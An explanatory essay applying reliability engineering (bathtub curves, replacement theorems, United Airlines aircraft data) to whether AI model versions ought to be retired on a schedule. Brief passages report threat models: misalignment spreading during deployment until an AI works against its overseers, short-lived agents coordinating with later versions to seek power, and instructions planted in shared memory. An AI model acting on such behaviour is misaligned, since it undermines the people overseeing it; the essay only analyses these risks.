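# Early failures of new AI models as an argument against replacing them on a schedule

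## The argument and the terms it needs

Companies that offer large AI models as a service replace them often. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds) in service under a name or a date. An update that changes the weights makes a new version, even if the product keeps its name. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in businesses, providers retire versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release. The guide treats this as something customers have to plan around. Whether retiring versions at a set age would also make people safer is a separate question.

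Scheduled replacement means retiring a version at a set age whether or not anyone has found a fault in it. The safety case for it is that it limits how long undetected faults stay in service. Most other remedies require someone to detect a problem first. A developer can fix a bug once someone reports it. A rollback, which returns users to the previous version, has to wait until someone notices that the new one has gone wrong. On-condition replacement, which retires an item when an inspection finds a sign of coming failure, works only if the inspection can detect that sign. If a model gives wrong doses for one rare drug and no test or user has caught the error, it still leaves service when the version reaches its retirement date.

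The closest published proposals give other reasons for a time limit. VentureBeat's *Could expiration dates for AI systems help prevent bias?*, written when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the standard example of a language model, describes a proposal to give models an expiry date like the one on food. The concern is drift, in which a model's predictions become outdated because the world changes and its training data do not. *Divide and conquer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a time limit for an artificial general intelligence, a system with intellectual abilities at least as broad as a person's. It compares this to presidential term limits, since a ruler who stays longer gathers more power. The post expresses doubt that the limit could be the main safeguard, because such a system might have reason to remove it. Undetected flaws are a better reason for a fixed date than drift or growing power,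 because people could in principle watch for those two and act when they saw them.

The objection is that the replacement has undetected flaws too, and nobody has used it yet. If new versions fail most in their first weeks or months, a schedule keeps moving users from versions that have passed this early period to versions that have not. The shorter the interval between replacements, the larger the share of their time users spend with versions still in that period. If the period lasts three months and versions are replaced monthly, users never work with a version that has passed it. Similar reasoning appeared earlier in aviation, where engineers at United Airlines concluded that overhauling most complex aircraft parts at a fixed age did little for their reliability.

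### Failure rate, exposure and the bathtub curve

The failure rate, which statisticians also call the hazard rate, is the rate at which failures occur at a given age, per unit of time or use. For things that fail once and are then scrap, such as light bulbs, the formula is

h(t) = f(t) / R(t)

where R(t) is the probability that a bulb still works at age t and f(t) is the probability density of failure at that age. In words: take the bulbs that have lasted until now, ask what fraction will fail in the next short stretch of time, and divide by the length of the stretch. A model version does not end with its first failure. It can give a thousand bad answers in a day and stay in service, so the natural quantity is the slope of a running count. If N(t) is the number of failures up to age t, the failure rate is the expected increase in N over the next short stretch, again divided by its length.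 Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat failures that interrupt an AI system's service as a recurring process of this kind.

The number of failures depends on what counts as one. Pan and colleagues include both wrong results and right results reached in an unacceptable way, such as through an unauthorized action or a breach of privacy. By their definition, a system that detects a gap in its own reasoning and passes the case to a person has worked reliably. They define risk as roughly the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and they note that most failures of AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools) are benign but some are catastrophic. A version could therefore fail less often while its risk rose, if the remaining failures were severe enough.

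Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts failures, measured in hours, miles or tasks. Suppose users report 100 failures in a version's first week, when it handles one million tasks, and 400 in its tenth, when it handles ten million. The count has quadrupled, but the failure rate has fallen from 100 per million tasks to 40. Pan and colleagues say that a count without exposure is not a rate, and that people rarely record exposure for AI systems. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest that cycles of use, calls to the algorithm or (for self-driving cars) miles may suit AI better than calendar time. Retirement dates normally go by calendar time, but a six-month-old model that hardly anyone has used is still nearly new by exposure.

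The failure rates of many manufactured products form a bathtub curve when plotted against age. The rate starts high and falls, a phase engineers call infant mortality, then stays low and steady while failures arrive more or less at random, and finally climbs as parts wear out. Backblaze, a cloud storage company that publishes failure records for its hard drives, found such a curve in its data up to 2013. Its *Drive Failure Over Time* (2021) reports that the drives failed at 5.1% a year during their first 18 months, 1.4% a year from then until they were three years old, and 11.8% a year between three and four. A company that replaced drives like these every 18 months would keep its whole stock in the 5.1% period, which is the objection to replacing on a schedule. One reply is that a company that never replaced them would reach the 11.8% period.

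The curve can change within a decade, so whether a class of things fails early has to be measured. In the 2021 data the high left side had almost disappeared, and Backblaze suggests that manufacturers may now catch the early failures themselves. Seagate, for example, runs new drives for a while before shipping them, which engineers call burn-in. By mid-2025, according to Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?*, drives in their first year failed at about 1.3% a year, and the rate peaked at 4.25% at an age of ten years and three months. The older pool also consisted of consumer drives. Staff had pulled many of them out of their casings, which risked bumping them, so handling may have caused some of the early failures in 2013.

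### Four premises

The objection to scheduled replacement needs the left side of the bathtub and a good deal besides. It goes through if four things hold.

1. A new version fails more often at first than it does later, per unit of exposure.
2. The later fall belongs to that version and does not pass to its successor.
3. Testing before release does not remove the early excess, that is, the failures a new version causes beyond its settled rate before it reaches that rate.
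4. No later rise in risk outweighs the early excess.

If new versions do not fail more at first, replacement does not reduce reliability and the objection does not apply. If they do, but developers can apply everything they learned from the old version to the new one, each successor starts out about as reliable as its predecessor had become. Carry-over is the share of the early excess failures that a successor avoids through its predecessors' fixes and tests and its own testing before release. Users go through the whole period of early failures at every replacement if there is no carry-over, and never return to it if carry-over is complete. Testing before release would spare users early failures, as burn-in seems to have done for hard drives, provided that testers can reproduce what users will do.

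The last premise is about wear-out, which for an AI model means anything that makes it more dangerous the longer it stays in use. All four premises are matters of degree. If a model fails somewhat more often when new and also wears out to some extent, the best schedule lies somewhere between replacing it constantly and never replacing it.

The first premise compares a version with its own later self, but a user who has to switch cares how the new version's first weeks compare with the old version's settled state. The two comparisons can give different results when models improve quickly. A successor might fail more often at first than it does later, yet be so much more reliable that its worst month is better than its predecessor's best. That would be a good reason to switch as soon as the better model is ready, but not to switch on a date fixed in advance, when a better model may not exist.

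### Why a failure rate falls

Whether the fall passes to a successor depends on what caused it, and there are at least three causes.

In *Effect of marital status on death rates. Part 2*, a study of death rates after abrupt changes in people's lives, Richmond and Roehner (2015) use computer chips to explain how weak units drop out of a batch of hardware. A thousand chips from one production line look identical, but some have small defects and fail first. The survivors then fail less often as a group, although no single chip has improved. This requires only that the units differ at the start. Copies of an AI model all have the same weights, so a provider running thousands of them has no weak ones to weed out. A flaw in one copy is also present in the others, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together.

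A similar selection can still happen among uses. A law firm that found a model unreliable on case citations would stop using it for them. The remaining tasks would be the ones the model does well, so its measured failure rate would fall even though the model had not changed. When a successor arrived, the firm might well try citations again.

People also repair faults. As long as the weights stay fixed, they have to make repairs in the software and rules around the model, such as its standing instructions, output filters and permissions. Pan and colleagues count any change of software or policy as a repair, and retraining too, although retraining yields a new version. Some repairs work with any model. For example, a developer can require a person to confirm before an agent deletes files, and can keep every past failure as a test for the next release. Other repairs fit only one version. *AI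 Assurance* describes a prompt, the written instruction that an application sends to a model, as a specification of behaviour that a different model may interpret differently. The guide adds that a business application often makes several separate model calls to handle one question, including calls to check safety, guess what the user wants, write the answer and format it. Each of those steps may need adjusting again after a switch. Short of data, these version-specific repairs are about the best reason to think that part of the fall in failures is lost when a model is replaced.

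The remaining cause is learning. Users find out which requests go wrong and check those answers, and operators learn what to watch. The evidence from hardware is thin, and it counts against the objection. Backblaze partly credits better practices among its data centre staff, along with better drives and servers, for the increase in its drives' lifespan between 2013 and 2021. But the staff improved while the company was buying new drives, so their skill outlasted the drives they learned on. General competence with AI models probably survives a switch too, but knowledge of one version's quirks does not, and it may even mislead people if they keep trusting the successor where its predecessor was reliable.

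### What age means when the weights do not change

A model's weights do not wear out as a hard drive's bearings do. A version that receives the same input under the same settings will behave next year as it behaves today, but everything around it changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which deals with products that contain a large language model (LLM), describes how such a feature can pass its tests and degrade afterwards because developers revise the prompts or the software that fetches documents for the model to read, or because the documents themselves are updated. It distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer to a given input changes. For a feature that answers tax questions, data drift might mean that more people ask about cryptocurrency, and concept drift might mean that the tax rate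 changes.

Several other things change while a version stays in service. Safeguards get tighter or looser. An agent with a memory accumulates notes from earlier work, some of them wrong. Users give the model more important tasks as they get used to it, and attackers have longer to study it. The "age" of a fixed model is a rough proxy for how much all of this has changed since someone last tested the model under its current conditions. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model, the documents or the tools change. By that standard, a two-year-old version whose documents and tools have stayed the same can be better understood than a two-month-old version whose tools changed yesterday.

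A model's age can be counted from its release or from the day a hospital adopts it. A hospital that adopts a version ten months after its release is on its first day with a ten-month-old model. If early failures come mainly from faults that the provider repairs for everybody, the hospital benefits from those ten months. If they come mainly from the hospital's own prompts and its staff's habits, the hospital starts from the beginning. Scheduled replacement restarts both counts, whereas late adoption restarts only the hospital's.

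Wear-out needs the same care, because replacement helps only against causes that it removes along with the old version. It removes stale training data, but a corrupted memory remains if the successor inherits it, and an attack that plants instructions in a document may work just as well on the next model. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* raises the more serious possibility that an AI that starts out with largely benign motivations can develop widespread dangerous ones during deployment. The post calls this the most plausible route in the near future to consistent adversarial misalignment, meaning AI that reliably works against the people in charge of it. If that is right, long deployment is itself a danger and a retirement date would help, as long as whatever changed the motivations does not reach the successor. A commenter on *Divide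 and conquer* saw a similar gap in time limits, arguing that agents with short lives have an incentive to coordinate with later versions of themselves, so a sequence of them could still seek power.

The case for a schedule is weaker when the flaw was there from the first day. Suppose the flaw does harm at a constant rate. Retiring the version stops that harm, but if the successor has as many hidden flaws on average, the expected harm per month stays the same. A schedule still helps if the harm from a single flaw grows with time, for instance because errors pile up in records that other people rely on, or because an attacker eventually finds the weakness. It also helps if a society can absorb small amounts of many different harms more easily than a large amount of one. Both are plausible, the second especially for a model that millions of people use, since all the copies share the flaw. But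 then the growth of the harm justifies the schedule, and the fact that a flaw is undetected does not justify it by itself.

### Earlier uses of these curves for AI

No known publication uses the early part of the bathtub curve to argue against replacing AI models on a schedule. Several writers have applied components of the argument to AI, mostly focusing on the later part of the curve. In *AI Asset Survival in the Age of Exponential Tech*, Kundalia and Kavida (2025) propose that companies draw a survival curve for each model they run, showing the probability S(t) that the model still performs acceptably at age t. They list drift and other internal decay, new regulation, and better rivals as causes of failure. Their main examples are GPT-3 and VGGNet, an image-recognition network from the 2010s. Newer models replaced both, although neither had got worse. The proposal is conceptual, and a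 curve that includes only these causes will tend to favour replacement because it leaves out the early failures of new models.

*Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site whose views are its authors' own, comes closest to the argument. It applies the whole bathtub curve to the life of an AI system, with early failures in design and development, random failures in operation, and wear-out when the algorithms grow obsolete or the data move beyond what the system learned. But its example of an early failure is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages in 2016, after its release to the public. This matters because if early failures ended before release, users would never encounter them, and the objection to replacing models on a schedule would fail. The post also says that risks often emerge only after deployment, and it describes "multiple, sequential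 and partly overlapped" bathtubs. A series of model versions, each with a high early failure rate, would fit that description, though the post draws no conclusion about how often to replace a model.

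## How the replacement interval changes the failure rate, worked with numbers

Suppose a rule obliges a provider to replace its model every T months. Between replacements the provider patches faults as they come up, and the model stays in service after each one. Every successor follows the same curve of failure rate against age, h(t), and people use the model equally heavily each month, so months can stand for exposure. H(T) is the average number of failures one version causes between its release and age T, which is the failure rate summed over those ages (the integral of h from 0 to T). Each stretch of T months brings H(T) failures, so the long-run failure rate is

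H(T) / T

Reliability engineers have used this calculation for decades. Nakagawa (1981), in *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure*, traces the underlying policy to Barlow and Hunter (1960), in *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, and calls it common for complex systems such as computers and aeroplanes. If a repair costs c1 and a scheduled replacement costs c2, Nakagawa's formula gives a cost per month of (c1·H(T) + c2)/T. Setting c1 to one and c2 to zero gives the failure rate, H(T)/T.

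In this literature, repair is "minimal", meaning it gets the unit working again without changing its failure rate. Patches to an AI product are different because they are one reason the rate falls. The formula still works if h(t) is the failure rate at age t with all the patches made by then in place.

### When the rate only falls

Take a failure rate of

h(t) = 0.5 + 2·exp(−t/2) incidents a month.

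All the inputs in this and the following examples are invented. A new version's failure rate starts at 2.5 incidents a month and falls towards 0.5, and the part above 0.5 halves about every six weeks. If the version ran indefinitely, that part would add up to 4 incidents, which is the early excess. The total number of incidents up to an age of T months is H(T) = 0.5·T + 4·(1 − exp(−T/2)).

In its first several months, a version causes about 4 more incidents than it would at its settled rate, and keeping it longer spreads those 4 over more months. Replacing the model every month gives an average of about 2.07 incidents a month, every 3 months 1.54, every 6 months 1.13, every 12 months 0.83 and every 24 months 0.67. If the provider never replaces the model, the average approaches 0.5, about a quarter of the rate with monthly replacement.

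If a model's failure rate only falls with age, keeping the model longer always lowers its average failure rate, whatever the exact numbers. The slope of H(T)/T is (h(T) − H(T)/T)/T, which is negative whenever the current rate, h(T), is below the average so far, H(T)/T. A falling rate is always below that average because all the earlier rates were higher. The effect can be small, though. With an early excess of 0.4 incidents instead of 4, yearly replacement would give 0.53 incidents a month against 0.5, and hardly anyone would choose a policy based on that difference.

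### Wear-out and the best interval

Now let the rate also rise by 0.02 incidents a month for each month of age. By the end of its third year a version causes 0.72 incidents a month more than it would without this wear-out. The average over a stay of T months goes up by half of 0.02·T, because the rise starts from zero. Once the early phase is over, the long-run rate is therefore close to

0.5 + 4/T + 0.01·T.

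A longer interval shrinks the middle term and increases the last one. In general, with an early excess E and a slope s, the two terms are E/T and s·T/2. Their sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, that is, where E/T² = s/2, which gives

T ≈ √(2E/s).

Here the best interval is √(8/0.02), or 20 months, which gives 0.90 incidents a month. At the best interval, the early excess and the wear-out contribute equally, in this case 0.2 incidents a month each.

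The square root makes the answer less sensitive to bad estimates. Someone who overestimates the early excess fourfold picks an interval only twice too long, and replacing at 40 months gives 1.00 incidents a month against the best possible 0.90. Replacing at 10 months also gives 1.00, but the rate soon rises steeply at shorter intervals. A three-month schedule gives 1.57, while a three-year schedule gives 0.97. Someone with only a rough idea of the curve would do better to err towards a longer interval, at least for this kind of incident.

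The formula assumes that the early phase is over before the replacement date. This holds at 20 months, because almost all of the 4 early incidents have occurred by then. The approximation fails if wear-out is much faster. If wear-out added more than one incident a month for each month of age, the total failure rate would rise from the first day, and early failures would no longer be an argument against scheduled replacement.

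Nakagawa's fixed cost of replacement is added to the early excess. Suppose that rewriting prompts and retraining staff costs as much as two incidents at every switch. The total per switch then rises from 4 incidents to the equivalent of 6, and the best interval rises from 20 months to about 24. In Nakagawa's own models the failure rate only rises, so this fixed cost is the only reason not to replace constantly. A company that budgets for the migration work but leaves out the early incidents will replace its models too often.

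Improvement in newer models is a reason to replace old ones. If the settled failure rate were 0.02 lower for each later month of release, a version that did not degrade would still fall behind the newest one as fast as in the wear-out example. The average gap would again be 0.01·T, and the best interval would again be 20 months. This steady improvement could not continue forever, because a failure rate cannot fall below zero. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) makes the related point that operators often choose the refresh interval for computing hardware by performance per watt, not physical wear.

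### What passes from one version to the next

All these figures assume no carry-over. With a carry-over of c, only E·(1 − c) of the early excess remains, and the best interval becomes √(2E(1 − c)/s). With 75% carry-over, 1 of the 4 excess incidents remains, the best interval falls to about 10 months, and the long-run rate falls to 0.70.

| Replacement every | Early excess of 4, no wear-out | Early excess of 4, with wear-out | 75% carry-over, with wear-out |
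|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.54 | 1.57 | 0.79 |
| 6 months | 1.13 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| 10 months | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 12 months | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 20 months | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 24 months | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 36 months | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

*Incidents per month in the long run. All inputs are invented.*

Even a three-month schedule with 75% carry-over has a lower failure rate (0.79) than the best schedule without carry-over (0.90). A provider in this position would gain more from turning old failures into tests for the next version than from finding the right retirement date. With complete carry-over, the early excess of failures disappears, and shorter intervals are better until the cost of switching outweighs the wear-out they avoid.

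A successor with carry-over is like a second-hand part in hardware. Nakagawa considers replacing every unit with a used one of age x, so that the failure rate follows the curve from age x to age x + T. A successor with 75% carry-over starts, in effect, 2.8 months into the early phase. A used engine comes with wear as well as proven parts, but a new model need not carry over any wear. It could in principle start after the early failures and before any wear-out. A second-hand part with a bathtub curve can do this only if the curve has a flat stretch in the middle.

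Retirement can also fail to remove wear-out, for instance when the successor inherits a corrupted memory. Nakagawa models this kind of imperfect maintenance in three ways. After maintenance, a unit may be as good as new with some probability and otherwise as worn as before, it may be younger by a fixed number of months, or it may keep a fixed fraction of its age.

Suppose a quarter of all replacements leave the cause of the wear-out in place, while each still brings the full 4 early incidents. Nakagawa's formula for a rate that rises linearly then multiplies the average wear-out by (1 + 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or five thirds. The best interval shortens from 20 months to about 15, because removing the wear-out takes more attempts, and the best achievable rate worsens from 0.90 to 1.02. A successor that always keeps a quarter of the accumulated wear gives the same figures in the long run. If each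 replacement removes a fixed six months of wear, any interval longer than six months lets wear build up from version to version until a replacement removes all of it.

*Modeling Repairs of Systems with a Bathtub-Shaped Failure Rate Function* (Varnosafaderani and Chukova, 2012) reports that most work on the effect of repairs assumes a failure rate that only rises. Under that assumption, renewing a system always improves it. If the failure rate follows a bathtub curve, renewal removes wear-out but brings back infant mortality, so carry-over and leftover wear need separate estimates rather than a single number for how "complete" the renewal is.

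### Denardo and Fox's theorem

Denardo and Fox (1966) proved in *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate* that it is never optimal to plan a replacement at an age where the failure rate is falling. This holds for both average cost per unit of time and total discounted cost. The result therefore rules out some replacement schedules even when the exact failure-rate curve is unknown.

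The theorem concerns age replacement, which differs from the policy of patching in the examples so far. Under age replacement, a unit stays until it fails or reaches its planned age, whichever comes first. A new unit then takes its place and the age goes back to zero. A planned replacement costs c1 and a replacement after failure costs c2, and there is a reason to plan only if c2 is larger. With R(t) again standing for the chance of surviving to age t, the long-run cost per month is

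C(T) = [c2·(1 − R(T)) + c1·R(T)] / (the sum of R(t) from 0 to T).

The denominator is the average time a unit spends in service.

For average cost, the theorem follows from comparing the cost of waiting with the average. Keeping a unit slightly past age T risks paying c2 instead of c1, at an expected cost of (c2 − c1)·h(T) per month. Waiting lowers the average cost if this is less than C(T) and raises it if it is more. Waiting must cost less than the average just before the best age and more just after it, so the failure rate cannot be falling there. If the failure rate is falling where the two costs are equal, the average cost is at a local maximum.

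The same reasoning works for patching, with h(T) in place of the cost of waiting and H(T)/T in place of C(T). The patching version usually fits AI models better, since a provider does not withdraw a model after every wrong answer. Belzunce, Martínez-Riquelme and colleagues (2026), in *Comparisons of policies based on relevation and replacement by a new one*, compared always patching after a failure with always installing a new unit. Patching leads to more failures by any given date if new units tend to outlast what remains of used ones, and to fewer if new units tend to fail sooner than used ones. For a failure rate that falls and later rises, they give an example in which neither policy is better throughout, and the one more likely to have avoided a second failure depends on the date.

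Denardo and Fox's theorem gives less guidance once wear-out begins. In the example with wear-out, the failure rate is lowest at about 7.8 months, so the theorem rules out any shorter schedule. It doesn't rule out a nine-month schedule, which still gives 1.03 incidents a month, compared with 0.90 at 20 months. The best replacement age is well past the low point because the failure rate must first rise to the average, which early failures have increased.

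*Burn-in and Maintenance Policies* (Mi, 1994) goes further for bathtub curves. According to the account of its theorem in *Burn-in for Repairable Systems* (Finkelstein and Cha, 2013), if staff patch units between replacements, the best replacement age is either after wear-out has begun or infinite, which means never replacing on a schedule. This rules out the flat middle of the curve as well as the falling part. Finkelstein and Cha also cover a mixed policy that resembles AI practice more closely, in which staff patch minor failures and replace the whole unit after a catastrophic one. The conclusion is the same if catastrophic failures are a constant share of all failures.

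How far the wear-out goes determines whether the best replacement age is finite. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) notes that age replacement has a single best age if the failure rate climbs without limit. If the rate levels off, Mi's condition subtracts the rate at each earlier age from the eventual rate and adds up the differences, with early failures counting as negative. Replacement is worthwhile only if the total exceeds the cost of a replacement divided by the cost of a repair. In the running example, with free replacement, the rate has to rise by 0.02 a month for more than 20 months to make up for the 4 early incidents. If the rise stops at 15 months, the rate settles at 0.8 and the best policy is never to replace the model. Someone who wants a retirement date therefore has to show both that a model gets more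 dangerous with age and that the danger keeps growing for long enough.

Some policies fall between a fixed replacement date and none. *Optimal Minimal-Repair and Replacement Problem Under Average Cost Criterion* (Ohnishi, 1997) proves that, when the failure rate rises without limit from the start, the policy with the lowest average cost uses two ages. Before the lower age, staff patch every failure. After it, they replace the unit at its next failure, or at the upper age if none occurs. The proof leaves out infant mortality, but the idea suits a provider that would rather switch models when it has to interrupt the service anyway.

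These calculations assume that the planner knows how the failure rate changes with age. *Adaptive Age Replacement* (Fox, 1966), a RAND memorandum from a reliability study for NASA's Apollo programme, considers units that are certain to wear out, but at a speed the planner doesn't know. Given some beliefs about that speed, a planner who must commit to one interval should never replace units before they fail, even though a finite interval would be best if the speed were known. Fox suggests that this happens because averaging several rising failure-rate curves can produce one that eventually falls. A long time without failure is evidence that the units age slowly. Two years without a known failure would be similar evidence about an AI model, but only for failures that people would have noticed, which excludes hidden flaws.

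### Harm that grows with the length of stay

The calculations so far count only incidents, so they leave out flaws that nobody notices. To include these, suppose that each new version has a 5% chance of having a serious hidden flaw, and that a flawed version does L^m units of harm if it stays in use for L years. One unit is the harm a flawed version does in its first year, and m determines how harm depends on time in use. These inputs are also invented.

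A single model used for five years does an expected harm of 0.05·5^m. Replacing the model every year gives five chances of getting a bad one, but each is used for only one year and does an expected harm of 0.05·1^m = 0.05. The five-year total is therefore 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 for any m.

With m = 0, a bad version does all its harm at once, however long it stays, as it would if it leaked its users' private files on its first day. The expected harm is 0.05 for the single model and 0.25 for the schedule. With m = 1, harm accumulates at a steady rate, as it would if a model kept giving the same wrong dose to the same number of patients. Both policies have an expected harm of 0.25. With m = 2, the harm done each month grows in proportion to the time the version has been in place, as it might when errors accumulate in other people's records. The expected harm is 1.25 for the single model and 0.25 for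 the schedule.

The possibility that a hidden flaw does more harm the longer a model stays in use supports scheduled replacement only when m is above 1, meaning that harm grows faster than in proportion to time in use. A schedule raises the chance that users will meet at least one bad version over five years from 5% to about 23%, but it limits the harm any one bad version can do.

These cases fit the earlier formula. Harm with m = 0 is an early excess of 0.05 per version, and harm with m = 2 is wear-out with a slope of 0.1 a year for each year of age. If a version's ordinary early failures cause harm of 0.05 in the same units, and hidden flaws follow m = 2, the best interval is √(2 × 0.05/0.1), or one year. If the early failures cause harm of 1.25, it is five years. The two sides of the dispute could therefore accept the same formula and disagree only about how much harm early failures cause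 and how fast unseen harm accelerates. The second number is almost impossible to measure before the harm is discovered.

The comparison changes if people sometimes find the flaw. If they discover it after one year on average, with the same chance in any month, and the repair ends the harm, then even with m = 2, one model kept for five years has an expected harm of about 0.10, while five yearly models have about 0.13. The schedule does less harm only if discovery takes longer than about 16 months on average. Detection cuts short the long periods of use of a flawed model that a schedule is meant to prevent, while each yearly successor can still introduce new flaws. The case for scheduled replacement is therefore strongest for flaws that stay hidden for years, and better monitoring weakens it.

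The 0.25 for yearly models also depends on each successor starting from zero. If every version has the same flaw and continues what its predecessor began, five one-year stays are equivalent to a single five-year stay, and with m = 2 the expected harm is 1.25 under either policy. Yearly replacement then adds the early failures of each new version and brings no benefit.

Yearly replacement can be worse than that. Suppose each version independently has a 5% chance of being bad, but anything a bad version starts continues under all its successors, good or bad. Instructions planted in a shared memory might work this way. The process then has five chances to start, and replacing the model never stops it. With m = 2, the expected harm over five years is about 2.63, more than twice that of keeping one model.

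The remedy in that case is to clear whatever passes from one version to the next. If all the growth in harm comes from the shared memory, clearing it once a year brings the expected harm back to 0.25. This works just as well when the same model stays in place, which avoids a new round of early failures. If the growth comes from what attackers have learned about the current model's weights, replacing the model helps but clearing the memory does not.

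## Aircraft parts at United Airlines, 1960s to 1978

Whether an age limit helps or harms depends on how the failure rate changes with age. Airlines began measuring this for aircraft parts in the late 1950s. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a book United Airlines produced for the US Department of Defense, describes what the airlines had believed until then and what the measurements showed.

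Airlines used to overhaul parts at fixed ages, a policy known as hard time. Mechanical parts wear out, so engineers assumed that every part had a correct overhaul age and that more frequent overhauls made it more reliable. In 1959 the US aviation regulator (the FAA) authorized the first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 jet, a programme that set overhaul ages for 339 items. Nobody knew the correct ages, so the limits started low and rose slowly. The FAA let airlines raise an engine's limit by at most 100 hours at a time, at least three months apart. Before each increase, inspectors took apart some engines that had reached the current limit and judged whether they could have run longer.

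United's inspectors were bad at judging from the condition of an engine's parts whether it could run longer between overhauls. In 1959 United was considering longer limits for two piston engines. Few Wright R-3350s lasted the permitted 1,300 hours, but the inspectors found those that did in very good condition and recommended an extension. Many Pratt & Whitney R-2800s reached their limit, but their parts looked worn and the inspectors advised against extending it. United's analysts had plotted failures against age and saw no reason to expect a sudden change just past either limit, so United extended both. The R-2800 eventually ran for 3,300 hours between overhauls, despite an adverse inspection report at each extension.

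Changes to the maintenance of the R-3350 engine had not reduced its high failure rate. In 1960 the FAA and the airlines formed a task force, which reported a year later that "reliability and overhaul time control are not necessarily directly associated topics". From February 1963, United kept six kinds of mechanical equipment, including the DC-8's cabin compressor, in service without overhaul limits while engineers took apart a few of the oldest units. Reliability did not fall. The airlines' later maintenance plan for the Douglas DC-10 set overhaul limits for only seven items, and the turbine engine was not one of them.

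### The six patterns

To draw a curve, United's analysts followed all the units of a part over a fixed period, such as three months, and split the part's ages into intervals. They calculated a failure rate for each interval by dividing the number of units that failed by the number that entered it. A unit that they observed for only part of an interval without a failure counted as half a unit. A unit's age was the time since its manufacture or its most recent overhaul or repair.

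The curves had six shapes. Four per cent of the parts followed the full bathtub curve, which Nowlan and Heap call pattern A. Another 2% had no early peak in failures but had a clear age at which failures began to climb (pattern B). These two groups, 6% of the total, were mostly simple parts such as tyres, brake pads and the cylinders of piston engines. For a further 5%, the chance of failure rose slowly throughout, with no age at which it began to rise sharply (pattern C).

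The remaining 89% had no wear-out phase, and Nowlan and Heap conclude that an age limit could not improve their performance. Their chance of failure eventually became constant, and the patterns differed only in the chance of failure early on. Pattern D starts low and climbs quickly to its constant level, pattern E is constant from the beginning, and pattern F starts high and falls to a level that stays constant or rises very slowly.

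Constantly replacing a pattern D part would in theory reduce failures, but its initial period of low failure rates is too short for this to be practical. The objection to scheduled replacement depends on how many parts follow pattern F.

The figure usually quoted for pattern F is 68%. In their discussion of the curves, Nowlan and Heap give only the combined 89% for D, E and F, but add that complex parts usually show some infant mortality. Tim Allen, an analyst at the US Navy's office for planning submarine maintenance, reports in *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* that most of the equipment in the United study had infant mortality. Both statements are consistent with 68%.

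Nowlan and Heap conclude that scheduled overhaul in many cases raises the overall failure rate, because it introduces high infant mortality into an otherwise stable system. For the early phase, their conclusion is consistent with the theorem on falling failure rates.

In Reliabilityweb's *Questioning machine repair*, the maintenance consultants Ron Moore and Douglas Plucknette blame many of these early failures on people. A bearing that someone forgot to lubricate will fail early however good its design. They also note that the published curves have no time scale. The early phase might last a day for an electronic instrument and a year for a transformer. Without the scale, an engineer can see that a part has an early phase but cannot tell whether a replacement interval is longer or shorter than that phase.

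### An engine that did benefit from an age limit

By contrast, an age limit would lower the failure rate of the Pratt & Whitney JT8D-7, which powered the Boeing 737. United analysed 58,432 hours of the engine's operation between May and July 1974. With no age limit, an engine ran for 1,811 hours on average before it failed, which is 0.55 failures per 1,000 hours. The rate would be 0.42 if mechanics removed every engine at 2,000 hours, and 0.37 if they removed it at 1,000 hours.

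If mechanics remove engines at 1,000 hours, for example, 69.2% reach that age and 30.8% fail first. Across both groups, engines average 838 hours in service. Nowlan and Heap divided 0.308 by 838 hours to get a failure rate of 0.37 per 1,000 hours.

For this engine, then, replacing sooner means fewer failures, but it also means more work.

| Age limit | Failures | Removals of working engines | Total shop visits |
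|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 368 | 826 | 1,193 |
| 2,000 hours | 416 | 302 | 718 |
| 3,000 hours | 487 | 106 | 593 |
| None | 552 | 0 | 552 |

*Per million hours of operation, calculated from the average lives and survival rates that Nowlan and Heap give. Rounding explains the small difference in the first row.*

Per million hours, a 2,000-hour limit prevents about 136 failures and sends 302 working engines to the shop. On shop costs alone, the limit saves money if overhauling a working engine costs less than about 45% as much as repairing a failed one. It could be worthwhile at a higher overhaul cost if failures also delay flights.

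These results come from a curve that the analysts, who were looking for wear-out, had smoothed to remove random ups and downs. The unsmoothed counts look more like a bathtub curve, as Nowlan and Heap remark. Engines within 400 hours of their last shop visit failed 7 times in 16,000 hours of operation, or 0.44 times per 1,000 hours. Engines between 800 and 1,600 hours failed 3 times in 13,700 hours, or 0.22 per 1,000. Beyond 1,600 hours there were 15 failures in 14,900 hours, or about 1 per 1,000.

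Without the smoothing, an age limit of 200 hours gives 0.48 failures per 1,000 hours, a limit of 1,600 hours gives 0.31, and a limit of 2,000 hours gives 0.44. By these figures, a very short schedule is also bad for the JT8D-7, and the best limit is somewhere in the middle. But the analysis includes only 30 failures. The difference between 7 early failures and 3 later ones could easily be chance, but the rise after 1,600 hours is much harder to explain that way. The engine is therefore better evidence of wear-out than of infant mortality.

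### Age limits, inspections and hidden failures

Nowlan and Heap recommend overhauling a part at a fixed age only if its chance of failure rises rapidly at an identifiable age, a large proportion of units survive to that age, and overhaul can restore the part's original resistance to failure. The age limit must also justify its cost or, where a failure would endanger people, reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The smoothed curve for the JT8D-7 engine has no rapid rise, and only 42% of the engines reach 2,000 hours.

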